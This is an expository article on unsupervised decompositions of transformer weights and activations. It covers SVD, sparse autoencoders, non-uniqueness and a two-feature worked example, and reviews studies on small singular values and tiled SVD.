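# Unsupervised decompositions of transformer weights and activations: SVD, non-negative matrix factorization and gradient-based linear transformations

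## Features, weights and activations, and why a factorization is not unique

Transformers are the neural networks behind modern language models. A transformer turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and outputs a score for every token that could come next. Training sets the weights, the numbers inside those layers, but nobody specifies what any particular weight is for. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work this out afterwards by examining the network's internals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) splits the reverse-engineering approach into three steps: decompose the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess.

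Matrix factorization is one way to do the decomposition step. A researcher takes a matrix of the model's weights or activations and rewrites it as a product of simpler matrices, hoping that these match what the network computes. These methods are unsupervised because they use no labelled examples. A supervised probe starts from a concept that someone has named in advance, such as whether a sentence is in French, and looks for it in the model's internal vectors. Factorization can, at least in principle, find concepts that nobody thought to look for, which a probe can't do. However, every matrix has infinitely many factorizations, and the matrix alone gives no reason to prefer one of them.

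### What the layers compute

At every token position the transformer carries one running vector, the residual stream. Each layer has two parts, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each part computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back. For the vector $h_{\ell-1}$ that enters layer $\ell$,

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

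so the residual stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of the architecture on this sum. Layers "read" the stream by multiplying it by one matrix, and "write" to it by multiplying their result by another. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

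Because the reading and writing are linear, one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and end up with a model that behaves exactly as before. Coordinate 17 of the residual stream therefore has no special status, and a slanted direction is as good a candidate for meaning as an axis. (This skips layer normalization, a rescaling step before each part of a layer. For a fixed input it is close to a linear map times a number, so researchers usually fold it into the neighbouring weights.)

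An attention module moves information between token positions. It has several heads that work in parallel, and each head has four weight matrices that affect its output only through two products, the QK matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ and the OV matrix $W_O W_V$. The QK matrix determines which positions the head attends to. It gives each pair of positions $i$ and $j$ a score $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual-stream vectors at those positions, and a softmax over $j$ turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one. The head then adds $W_O W_V x_j$, multiplied by the attention weight, to the stream at position $i$, so the OV matrix determines what the head copies. Both products are large matrices of low rank because each head works through a small inner space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions.

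The MLP works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_{\mathrm{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}}h + b_{\mathrm{in}}) + b_{\mathrm{out}}.$$

Each row of the input weights $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ is a direction in the residual stream, and the corresponding neuron measures how far $h$ points along it. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each neuron separately; in the original transformer it is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the output weights $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ is the direction that one neuron adds back to the stream. Because $\sigma$ acts on one coordinate at a time, the coordinates inside the MLP have a special status, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a privileged basis in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The residual stream does not have a privileged basis.

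Weight matrices are fixed maps, the same for every input once training ends. Activations are data collected by running the model, so saving the residual stream after some layer for a million tokens gives a matrix with a million rows. A factorization of weights requires no text, but it ignores which inputs occur. A factorization of activations depends on the choice of text, which can matter a lot. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which dictionaries of directions learned from ordinary pretraining text generally had no good direction for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries learned from chat transcripts did.

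A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, taken at one particular input. It describes how small changes to that input affect the output, and it can depend on both the weights and the activations. For a linear map, the Jacobian is the weight matrix at every input. For an MLP with ReLUs, it can change from input to input, because neurons that output zero contribute nothing to the derivative and different inputs set different neurons to zero.

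### Why directions and not neurons

The obvious unit of analysis is the single neuron, meaning one coordinate of a component's output. In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) surveyed methods for studying neurons, including reading the texts that excite a neuron most, training classifiers on neurons, and switching neurons off. The hard cases they listed include neurons that play different roles in different contexts. They also noted that switching neurons off to find groups that act together would mean trying every combination, which is infeasible.

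Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and they are common. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found that the residual-stream coordinate that best tracked apostrophes in a small language model carried different information at different levels of activation. They also learned a direction from the same activations that was not aligned with any single coordinate. It responded mostly to apostrophes, and more weakly to other punctuation.

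Neurons can be polysemantic simply because of the choice of coordinates, which is harmless. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features that lie exactly on two neuron axes. Rotating the features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the two directions are still perpendicular and rotating back loses nothing.

Superposition is the more troublesome cause. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than $d$ features must let some overlap. Shi and colleagues work through an example with three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is active, with strength $t$, measuring the activation along the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which recovers the feature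 strengths exactly. If all three features are active with equal strength, the vectors sum to zero, and no method can distinguish that input from one with no active features. Superposition is useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), small ReLU networks learned arrangements like this, with features at the corners of triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. The paper called it "very unclear" what to generalize to real networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can appear even when a network has enough neurons for every feature.

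Either way, the natural unit is a direction. Most of this work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, under which an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on that input. Barez and colleagues list a good deal of evidence both that some concepts work this way and that others don't, so the hypothesis is better treated as an approximation that holds for some concepts.

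A feature, in the sense that matters here, is a property of the input that the model represents and also uses. A direction that comes out of a decomposition is only a candidate feature until somebody shows that the model uses it, and the two standard checks are interventions:

- Ablation removes the direction from the activations while the model runs, and the researcher observes what changes in the output. When Cunningham and colleagues removed one of their apostrophe directions, the main effect was a lower score for "s" as the next token, which is about what one would expect from a feature that helps to predict "let's".
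- Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations, to see whether the output moves the way the proposed label predicts. Success does not make the direction the whole story. A language model may have a direction that turns refusals on and off and, as Barez and colleagues point out, represent refusal in other places as well.

### The older methods and their main competitor

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to it, and so on. It is fast and has an exact solution, and for a given number of directions no other choice reconstructs the centred activations better. However, the directions of largest variation are not necessarily the most meaningful. On one benchmark that Barez and colleagues cite, PCA did worse than most of the other methods tested, both at detecting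 concepts and at steering.

Its close relatives are the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix into a sum of maps that each act on a single direction, and non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which builds a matrix from parts that can be added but not subtracted. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that none of the three was still a predominant way to decompose language models. They attribute this to superposition. Dimensionality reduction cannot return more directions than the activations have dimensions, so if a layer with 1,000 dimensions holds 10,000 features, it cannot recover most of them.

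The sparse autoencoder (SAE) became the dominant method. It is a small network trained to rewrite each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues compute the strength of each direction as $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b)$ and the reconstruction as $\hat{x} = M^\top c$, and train the network to minimize $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|c\|_1$. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the total strength, which pushes most entries of $c$ to zero. The dictionary can contain several times more directions than the activation vector has dimensions.

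Cunningham and colleagues compared SAE directions with PCA, independent component analysis (ICA, which looks for statistically independent sources), random directions and the raw coordinates, on the residual stream of a small Pythia language model. A language model wrote a description of each direction from texts that activated it, then used the description to predict how strongly the direction would respond to other texts. Each direction's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. SAE directions scored far better overall, but their lead shrank with depth. By layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they showed minimal improvement.

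Sharkey and colleagues report that replacing GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of a 16-million-direction SAE raised its prediction loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. They also object that an SAE describes a mechanism's inputs and outputs but not the mechanism itself, which is in the weights.

The surveys of 2026 leave more room for other approaches. Shi and colleagues sort the field into four families:

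- probes for a named feature;
- sparse dictionaries such as SAEs;
- sparse substitutes for a whole sublayer's computation;
- decompositions of the trained weights.

Applying SVD to a weight matrix is a simple method related to that last family. For activations, Barez and colleagues report that semi-NMF, a variant of NMF that accepts negative activations, has matched SAEs in small-scale evaluations but has rarely been compared with them systematically at large scale. They also report that a 2026 reworking of ICA performed comparably to SAEs. Poor implementations may explain some of the older methods' weak results.

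### One matrix, many factorizations

Put $n$ activation vectors into the rows of a matrix $X$, and suppose that $X = AB$. The rows of $B$ are $k$ directions, and each row of $A$ lists how much of every direction one input contains. Now take any invertible $k \times k$ matrix $R$. Since $RR^{-1}$ is the identity,

$$X = AB = (AR)(R^{-1}B).$$

The new pair fits the data exactly as well as the old one. More data does not help, because the identity holds for every possible row. A general $R$ changes the directions themselves, but some choices are harmless because they only reorder, flip or stretch the directions and adjust the amounts to compensate. Shi and colleagues therefore count a set of directions as identified when a method recovers it up to order, sign and scale.

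Weights have the same freedom. In an attention head, replacing $W_O$ by $W_O R$ and $W_V$ by $R^{-1}W_V$, for any invertible $R$, does not change the OV matrix $W_O W_V$, so everything the head copies stays the same. A row of $W_V$ therefore has no meaning on its own, which is a good reason to decompose the product.

Two features in a plane are enough to show what goes wrong. Let the residual stream have two dimensions, and let it hold the features

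$$f_1 = (1, 0), \qquad f_2 = (0.6, 0.8).$$

Both have length one, and the angle between them is about 53 degrees. Each is active on half of the inputs, always with strength 1, and they are never active together, so $X$ contains only two distinct rows, $f_1$ and $f_2$. A later layer reads the stream with a weight matrix whose rows are the same two vectors:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

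On an $f_1$ input this matrix returns $(1, 0.6)$, and on an $f_2$ input $(0.6, 1)$. The active feature's entry is always the largest, but 0.6 of that feature leaks into the other entry. With two features in two dimensions, the example is not superposition in the sense of more features than dimensions, but it meets Shi and colleagues' broader definition, which is overlap plus recoverability. The example isolates the overlap because a method that returns only two directions still has enough directions to match both features.

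Here are three exact factorizations of the activations.

| Directions | Amounts on an $f_1$ input | Amounts on an $f_2$ input |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.8 |
| $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.4, 0.8)$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

The top row gives the model's true features, and the middle row gives the two neuron axes. The bottom row is misleading because its direction $(-0.4, 0.8)$ is not a feature of this model, yet its amount is 1 whenever $f_2$ is active and 0 otherwise. Someone who labelled this direction from the inputs that activate it would call it "$f_2$", and the label would be right on every input. But subtracting the direction from an $f_2$ input leaves $(1, 0)$, so the ablation turns $f_2$ into the other feature instead of deleting it.

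A method needs an assumption from outside the data to choose among such answers. SAEs assume sparsity, which works here because only the true pair represents each input with a single direction. It works less reliably in real models. Barez and colleagues note that sparse dictionaries are guaranteed to be unique when their directions are close to perpendicular, a condition that language models probably violate. They also note that often fewer than half of an SAE's directions reappear when training starts from a different random seed.

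The factorization methods rest on other assumptions:

- Orthogonality: PCA and SVD require the directions to be perpendicular to one another, which $f_1$ and $f_2$ are not.
- Non-negativity: NMF and semi-NMF forbid negative amounts, so that parts can add up but never cancel by subtraction. All the amounts in the table satisfy this, so the rule needs further conditions before it singles out one answer.
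- Effect on later layers: the local interaction basis (LIB) uses Jacobians to choose directions by how much a change along them alters the next layer, so that variation which the next layer ignores drops out.

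## Singular value decomposition of a weight matrix and its assumptions

A matrix can be factored in many ways. Singular value decomposition (SVD) selects one by requiring the input directions to be perpendicular to each other, and likewise for the output directions. Every matrix has such a decomposition, and a standard numerical routine computes it from the weights without any training or text, so SVD takes little compute to try on a language model. However, the perpendicular directions it returns need not be the ones the model uses.

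### The decomposition

*Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*, an explainer for people who study transformers, decomposes a matrix $M$, which turns an input vector $x$ into $Mx$, by looking for the inputs that $M$ stretches most. The first is the unit vector $v_1$ for which $\|Mv_1\|$ is as large as possible. That length is $s_1$, and $u_1 = Mv_1/s_1$ is the direction of the output. The same search among the unit vectors perpendicular to $v_1$ gives $v_2$, $s_2$ and $u_2$. The search continues among unit vectors perpendicular to all the earlier ones until $M$ sends every remaining input to zero.

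The $v_i$ are perpendicular by construction, and the $s_i$ can only shrink because each search has fewer vectors to choose from. It is less obvious that the $u_i$ are perpendicular too. Tilt $v_1$ slightly towards $v_2$:

$$\|M(v_1 + \varepsilon v_2)\|^2 = s_1^2 + 2\varepsilon s_1 s_2\,(u_1\cdot u_2) + \varepsilon^2 s_2^2.$$

The squared length of the input grows only from 1 to $1+\varepsilon^2$. If $u_1\cdot u_2$ were not zero, a tiny $\varepsilon$ of the right sign would lengthen the output in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and the input hardly at all, so $M$ would stretch the tilted vector more than $v_1$. That contradicts the choice of $v_1$, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are perpendicular, and the same argument covers every later pair. The result is

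$$M = \sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^\top, \qquad Mx = \sum_i s_i\,(v_i\cdot x)\,u_i.$$

The $v_i$ and $u_i$ are the input and output singular vectors, and the $s_i$ are the singular values. Each term takes the input's component along $v_i$, scales it by $s_i$, and writes the result along $u_i$.

Like a term of an SVD, an MLP neuron detects one direction and writes along another. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* points out that SVD terms, unlike neurons, have no nonlinearity and are all perpendicular to each other. An MLP usually has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so its neurons can't all be perpendicular.

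The number of nonzero singular values is the rank of $M$. Let $M_k$ be the sum of the first $k$ terms. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no matrix of rank $k$ or less is closer to $M$ than $M_k$ is. This holds if we measure distance by the sum of squared differences between entries, where the error is $s_{k+1}^2 + s_{k+2}^2 + \dots$, or by the largest error on any unit input, where the error is $s_{k+1}$. For the second measure, the proof is that if $B$ has rank $k$ or less, some unit vector $z$ in the space spanned by $v_1,\dots,v_{k+1}$ satisfies $Bz=0$, so the error on $z$ is $\|Mz\|$, which is at least $s_{k+1}$.

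The theorem concerns the entries of the matrix and its outputs on arbitrary inputs. It has no direct bearing on the model's predictions.

### Which matrices, and why some have low rank

Researchers apply SVD to four kinds of weight matrix in a transformer.

- OV matrix: $v_i$ is a direction that the head picks up at the position it attends to, and $u_i$ is the direction that it adds at the position it writes to.
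- QK matrix: the attention score becomes $\sum_k s_k (u_k\cdot x_i)(v_k\cdot x_j)$, so each term pairs a direction at the attending position $i$ with a direction at the attended position $j$.
- MLP input weights: $v_i$ lies in the residual stream, and $u_i$ is a pattern over the neurons.
- MLP output weights: $v_i$ is a pattern over the neurons, and $u_i$ lies in the residual stream.

For attention heads it makes sense to decompose the two products, since the four separate matrices are not unique.

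The OV and QK matrices have low rank because each head works through a small inner space. In GPT-2 medium, the residual stream has 1,024 dimensions and each head has 64, so an OV matrix has 1,024 rows and columns but at most 64 nonzero singular values. A full SVD still returns 1,024 vectors on each side, but the last 960 have singular values of zero and no individual meaning.

The post *spectral taxonomy of qk circuits in transformer models* notes that a QK matrix in Llama 3.1 405B has 16,384 rows and columns, which makes a direct SVD computationally demanding and sensitive to rounding errors. Finding an orthonormal basis for each of the matrix's two thin factors, then decomposing the small square matrix that remains between them, takes less computation.

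### SVD of the two-feature example

The example matrix has the two features as its rows:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The input singular vectors are the eigenvectors of $W^\top W$, and the singular values are the square roots of its eigenvalues. The eigenvalues add up to 2 and multiply to 0.64, so they are 1.6 and 0.4, and the singular values are about 1.26 and 0.63.

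| Term | Singular value | Detects | Writes | Output on an $f_1$ input | Output on an $f_2$ input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | $(0.894,\ 0.447)$ | $(0.707,\ 0.707)$ | $(0.8,\ 0.8)$ | $(0.8,\ 0.8)$ |
| 2 | 0.63 | $(0.447,\ -0.894)$ | $(0.707,\ -0.707)$ | $(0.2,\ -0.2)$ | $(-0.2,\ 0.2)$ |

Adding the two terms gives $(1, 0.6)$ on an $f_1$ input and $(0.6, 1)$ on an $f_2$ input, so the decomposition is exact. But neither input direction is a feature. The first lies halfway between $f_1$ and $f_2$, about 27 degrees from each, so both activate it equally. The second points along $f_1 - f_2$, so $f_1$ activates it positively and $f_2$ negatively.

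Keeping only the largest term does worse than that. It preserves 80% of the squared size of the weights (1.6 out of 2), the most any rank-one matrix can. But its output is $(0.8, 0.8)$ on every input, so the output can't be used to determine which feature was active, because all of that information is in the smaller term.

Changing the angle between the features does not help much. If the rows of the matrix are two unit features with cosine $c$, the singular values are $\sqrt{1+c}$ and $\sqrt{1-c}$, and the input directions point along the sum and the difference of the features. SVD recovers the features when they are perpendicular, the outputs that the matrix assigns to them are perpendicular, and the matrix scales each feature by a different amount. With $f_2 = (0,1)$ and a second row of $(0, 0.5)$, SVD would return $f_1$ and $f_2$.

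A third feature in the plane could not appear as a separate term. If the next layer also read $f_3 = (-0.6, 0.8)$, $W$ would gain a third row but still have only two columns, so its rank would be at most 2 and the SVD would still have two terms. Similarly, a real head with 64 inner dimensions has at most 64 terms, however many features it copies.

### What the decomposition leaves open

SVD is close to unique, but it has some freedom left, and part of that freedom matters in practice.

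The signs of the singular vectors are arbitrary, because replacing $u_i$ by $-u_i$ and $v_i$ by $-v_i$ leaves the product $u_i v_i^\top$ unchanged. "Detect $v_i$ and write $u_i$" describes the same term as "detect $-v_i$ and write $-u_i$", and which version is returned depends on the software. Because each term is linear, it works in both directions. In the example, the second term handles $f_1$ at its positive end and $f_2$ at its negative end, and the algebra gives no reason to treat only one end as the feature. Anyone who interprets singular vectors through words, as Beren Millidge and Sid Black did in 2022 when they found clusters of related words, therefore has to look at both ends.

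The directions themselves become arbitrary when singular values coincide. Suppose $s_1 = s_2 = s$. The two terms together are

$$s\,[u_1\ u_2]\,[v_1\ v_2]^\top = s\,\big([u_1\ u_2]R\big)\big([v_1\ v_2]R\big)^\top$$

for any $2\times 2$ rotation $R$, because $RR^\top$ is the identity. The rotated vectors are still perpendicular unit vectors, so they form an equally valid SVD. The weights determine the plane that the pair spans, but they do not determine any direction within it. Three unit features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, produce exactly this situation. Both singular values equal $\sqrt{1.5}$, and any two perpendicular axes will do.

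Sule, Spencer and Czaja (2024), in *On the limits of neural network explainability via descrambling*, dismiss exact ties as a practical worry, since an arbitrarily small change to the weights breaks them. Near-ties are another matter. The same paper uses a version of the Davis–Kahan theorem, which bounds how far an eigenvector moves when a symmetric matrix $A$ changes by a small amount $E$:

$$\|\hat{u} - u\|^2 \le \frac{8\,\|E\|_F^2}{\delta^2}.$$

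$\delta$ is the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues and $\|E\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $E$. Input singular vectors are eigenvectors of $M^\top M$, so the bound applies to them, and $\delta$ is then the gap between neighbouring squared singular values. The bound becomes uninformative as this gap approaches zero.

Suppose the two features in the example are almost perpendicular, with cosine 0.01. The singular values are then 1.005 and 0.995, and the first input direction is still halfway between the features, now about 45 degrees from each. Changing a single weight by 0.02 can change the cosine to $-0.01$, which swaps the order of the two terms and turns the top direction by 90 degrees. Individual singular directions are therefore least meaningful when features are nearly perpendicular and equally strong, although this sounds like the ideal case for SVD. A plot of the singular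 values helps identify stable directions. Where the values fall off steadily, individual directions are fairly stable, and where they plateau, only the space spanned by the corresponding directions deserves an interpretation.

Normalization raises the question of which matrix to decompose in the first place. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The division does no harm, since for a given input it scales every term equally. Subtracting the mean removes one direction of the residual stream, the one in which all coordinates are equal, so any part of a singular vector along that direction has no effect in the model. The gains change the answer more. If the step before $W$ multiplies the second coordinate by 2, the full map from the residual stream is

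$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its first input direction is about $(0.485, 0.875)$. It was $(0.894, 0.447)$ without the gain, so the direction has turned by more than 30 degrees. Folding the gains into the weights gives the map that the model applies to the stream, which is a good argument for doing so, but the two choices do lead to different lists of directions.

MLP weights can also be rescaled in a way unrelated to normalization. With a ReLU, one can double a neuron's input weights and bias and halve its output weights without changing the function the network computes. Doubling the first row of $W$ moves the top input direction to about $(0.992, 0.126)$, only 7 degrees from $f_1$, and doubling the second row instead moves it to 7 degrees from $f_2$. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different singular vectors. The OV and QK products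 do not have this problem.

The widely used open-source library TransformerLens includes *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, which computes singular vectors for OV matrices and for MLP input and output weights. The tool's documentation warns that numerical instability makes its results inconsistent across devices, and that the library's default way of loading a model does not reproduce the original SVD results very well.

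### The case for treating top singular vectors as features

Suppose a researcher computes the SVD of a weight matrix and treats the singular vectors with the largest singular values as features. The reasoning has four premises:

1. The matrix acts on features as linear directions.
2. The features that one matrix handles are perpendicular to one another.
3. A large singular value means that the term is important to the model.
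4. The weights are enough, and one doesn't need to know which inputs occur.

The linearity assumption is safest for the OV matrix, because a head's output is a linear function of what it attends to once the attention weights are fixed. The QK matrix is linear in each of its two inputs, but a softmax follows, so the effect of one term on the attention weights depends on all the other scores.

The premise fails for MLPs because they have a nonlinearity in the middle. If a ReLU follows the example matrix, it leaves the complete outputs, $(1, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, 1)$, unchanged because they are positive. But applying the ReLU to the two SVD terms separately on an $f_2$ input changes the second term from $(-0.2, 0.2)$ to $(0, 0.2)$, so the terms sum to $(0.8, 1)$ instead of $(0.6, 1)$. One therefore cannot follow a single term through an MLP.

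One response is to keep only the side of each decomposition that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The input directions of $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ describe what the neurons can read from the stream, and the output directions of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ describe what they can write to it. This holds whatever the neurons do in between, but it no longer pairs each direction read with a direction written. A more radical response is to change the architecture to a bilinear MLP, which replaces the nonlinearity with a product and so allows an exact decomposition of the weights.

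The perpendicularity premise looks weak given superposition, and the two-feature example shows that overlap alone, without any crowding, is enough to make SVD fail. Defenders of the premise can answer that perpendicularity only has to hold within one matrix. A model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and the singular vectors of one head need not be perpendicular to those of another, so the model can have far more singular directions than dimensions. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* adds that having a small number of independent terms is one reason to expect an SVD to be interpretable.

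I find neither reply a reason to believe that a trained head keeps its features perpendicular.

They show only that the premise is not ruled out. *svd on weight differences for model auditing* looks for separate trained behaviours in separate singular components, but concedes that there is "no strong theoretical reason" for gradient descent to arrange them that way.

### Small singular values

The Eckart–Young theorem supports the premise that directions with larger singular values are more important, but only if "important" means "accounts for much of the matrix". Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, tested whether these directions also matter more to the model's performance, using BERT, Pythia 410M and Llama 3.1 8B.

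Their starting point is what an untrained matrix looks like. If the entries of an $m\times n$ matrix, with $m \le n$, are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, then for large matrices nearly all singular values fall between

$$\sigma\sqrt{n}\,\big(1-\sqrt{m/n}\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma\sqrt{n}\,\big(1+\sqrt{m/n}\big),$$

and the Marchenko–Pastur law gives their distribution inside that band. Values outside the band are a sign that training has changed the matrix. The shape of the matrix matters here. A square matrix has a band that starts at zero, which leaves no room below it. An MLP input matrix with four times as many neurons as stream dimensions has a band from $0.5\,\sigma\sqrt{n}$ to $1.5\,\sigma\sqrt{n}$, so training can push singular values out at either end.

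The baseline also depends on whether one decomposes a single matrix or a product. A product of two random matrices has a different spectrum from a single random matrix, so *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* uses a separate baseline for the QK matrix. Staats and colleagues decomposed the attention module's query, key, value and output matrices individually.

Large outliers appeared where expected, most strongly in the query matrices. The attention-output matrices stayed close to random. Similarly, Conjecture's *basic facts about language models during training* reports that their weights remain mostly Gaussian throughout training. Surprisingly, several non-square matrices, including the MLP matrices of BERT and Pythia, also had singular values below the random band.

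To see whether these small singular values were meaningful, Staats and colleagues ran text through the models, computed the principal components of each layer's input activations, and measured how closely each input singular vector matched its best-fitting principal component. In one BERT MLP input matrix, the match exceeded 0.5 for the largest and smallest singular values, which is substantial in 768 dimensions, and was considerably lower for those in between. During Pythia's pre-training, singular vectors with large singular values began to align with the data within the first 1,000 updates, whereas those with small singular values in the MLP matrices mostly did so later.

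Staats and colleagues next sorted the singular values of each Pythia matrix into ten equal groups by size, set one group to zero in all matrices of one type, and measured how much the model's perplexity (a measure of its prediction error) rose. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity most. In the MLP matrices, however, removing the smallest tenth raised it more than removing groups from the middle, even though a ranking by singular value would put those directions last.

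Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. When they removed the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning, the final accuracy stayed within the variation between random seeds. When they removed the same tenth after fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply. They conclude that fine-tuning works primarily through the corresponding directions. The comparison supports only the weaker claim that a fine-tuned model can depend heavily on directions that a low-rank approximation would discard first, because a model that loses these directions before fine-tuning has the whole of fine-tuning to make up for the loss. After fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum, according to the NeurIPS 2025 version of *Small Singular Values Matter*.

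The variance that term $i$ contributes to the output is $s_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(v_i\cdot x)$, so a direction with a small singular value can still contribute much of the variance if the inputs vary a lot along it. In the two-feature example, $v_1\cdot x$ is 0.894 on every input, so the first term contributes no variance and the smaller term contributes all of it. Staats and colleagues suggest a related mechanism for non-square matrices, in which every singular value starts out above zero, so training can lower one of them to weaken a direction relative to the others.

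These results are evidence against interpreting only the first few singular vectors, but they don't show that individual vectors with small singular values are features. Staats and colleagues removed a tenth of the spectrum at a time from every layer, so they didn't test vectors individually, and matching a principal component is weak evidence that a vector is meaningful.

### Weights without data

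If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the covariance of $Mx$ is proportional to $MM^\top$, and its eigenvectors are the output singular vectors $u_i$. The weights alone then give the directions in which the output varies. Sule and colleagues use this fact for networks with idealized data. Real activations are far from that ideal, so the singular vectors can differ from the directions in which the output varies.

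Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found misleading weights in a one-layer transformer. They trained the model with a 256-dimensional residual stream and no normalization, so that each path through it is a fixed product of matrices. They wrote out the direct weights between tokens, positions, learned MLP features and output scores, about 331 million weights. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. They attribute such weights to interference, in which too many connections share the same 256 dimensions and some large weights are side effects that other paths override.

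They also ranked the weights by estimated effect on the model's output distribution and removed the lowest 70%, which raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. Ranking by size did far worse. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, however, the largest weights did point to plausible Chinese continuations. These weights connect pairs of units and are not singular terms, but SVD has the same difficulty, since the weights do not show which strong connections are ever used.

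In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026), of the company Aquin Labs, directly tested weight-based directions on real inputs. They split the columns of a weight matrix into tiles, usually of 512 columns, and computed a separate SVD for each tile. They kept the top one or two terms from each, treating each term as a trigger, a strength and a direction to write. They ran the test on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers with seven weight matrices each, using 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text.

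The main measure is the share of a matrix's actual output energy (squared length) that lies along a given direction, minus the share along a random direction. At layer 12, the tiled directions of the MLP output matrix averaged 0.122, compared with 0.015 for the same number of directions from an SVD of the whole matrix. For the attention output matrix, the figures were 0.202 and 0.090. Tiling scored higher at every depth for both matrices, except in the last layer's MLP output matrix, where the two methods tied.

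This comparison favours tiling because directions from a single SVD are perpendicular, so their shares of the energy cannot add up to more than one. At the default settings the MLP output matrix has 18 tiles with two directions each, and 36 perpendicular directions can average at most 1/36, or about 0.028. Directions from different tiles can point almost the same way, in which case the same energy is counted more than once. An average of 0.122 over 36 directions requires a lot of this overlap. The result is better evidence that the output has a few dominant directions than that tiling finds more mechanisms. The tile boundaries in an MLP are also arbitrary, since one can reorder the neurons without changing the model.

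A second check measured how much of the output the best eight tiled directions for each token can reconstruct. At layer 6, with one direction per tile, the explained share exceeded that of random directions by 0.54 for the MLP output matrix and 0.78 for the attention output matrix. Adding more directions per tile changed this gap little. This result is stronger than the first check's because duplicate directions don't improve a reconstruction.

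In a third, causal check, Manvi and Tajreen added a direction, scaled by two, to the residual stream and compared the resulting changes in token scores with the direction's vocabulary projection (the direction multiplied by the unembedding matrix, which produces those scores). Gemma-2 normalizes each module's output before adding it to the stream, so they had to add the direction after that normalization. The rank correlation for the MLP output matrix was close to zero in the earliest layers and reached about 0.91 in the last. The high value in the last layer is unsurprising, since little computation remains before the output.

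All 182 combinations of matrix and layer passed, but the thresholds were low. A direction had to beat random ones by 0.005 on the energy measure, or by 0.002 for some matrices. The causal check required a rank correlation of 0.05 or a similarly small overlap between the top 20 tokens, which two shared tokens would satisfy. This check applied to only two of the seven matrices, and a failure before layer 6 did not count. Manvi and Tajreen call the test pre-registered, but their program also searched over tile sizes and kept the best passing trial. They do not claim the directions have human-readable meanings.

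The most informative result for the fourth premise is that two of the seven matrices, the attention module's value matrix and one of the MLP's two input matrices, did not pass with their raw weights. Gemma's MLP multiplies the output of that input matrix by a second set of activations, the gate, so Manvi and Tajreen rescaled the matrix's rows by the average gate activations on their text. For the value matrix, they fitted a new linear map from the module's inputs to the values after attention had mixed them across positions. Both fixes require running text through the model.

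## Reading singular vectors as lists of words

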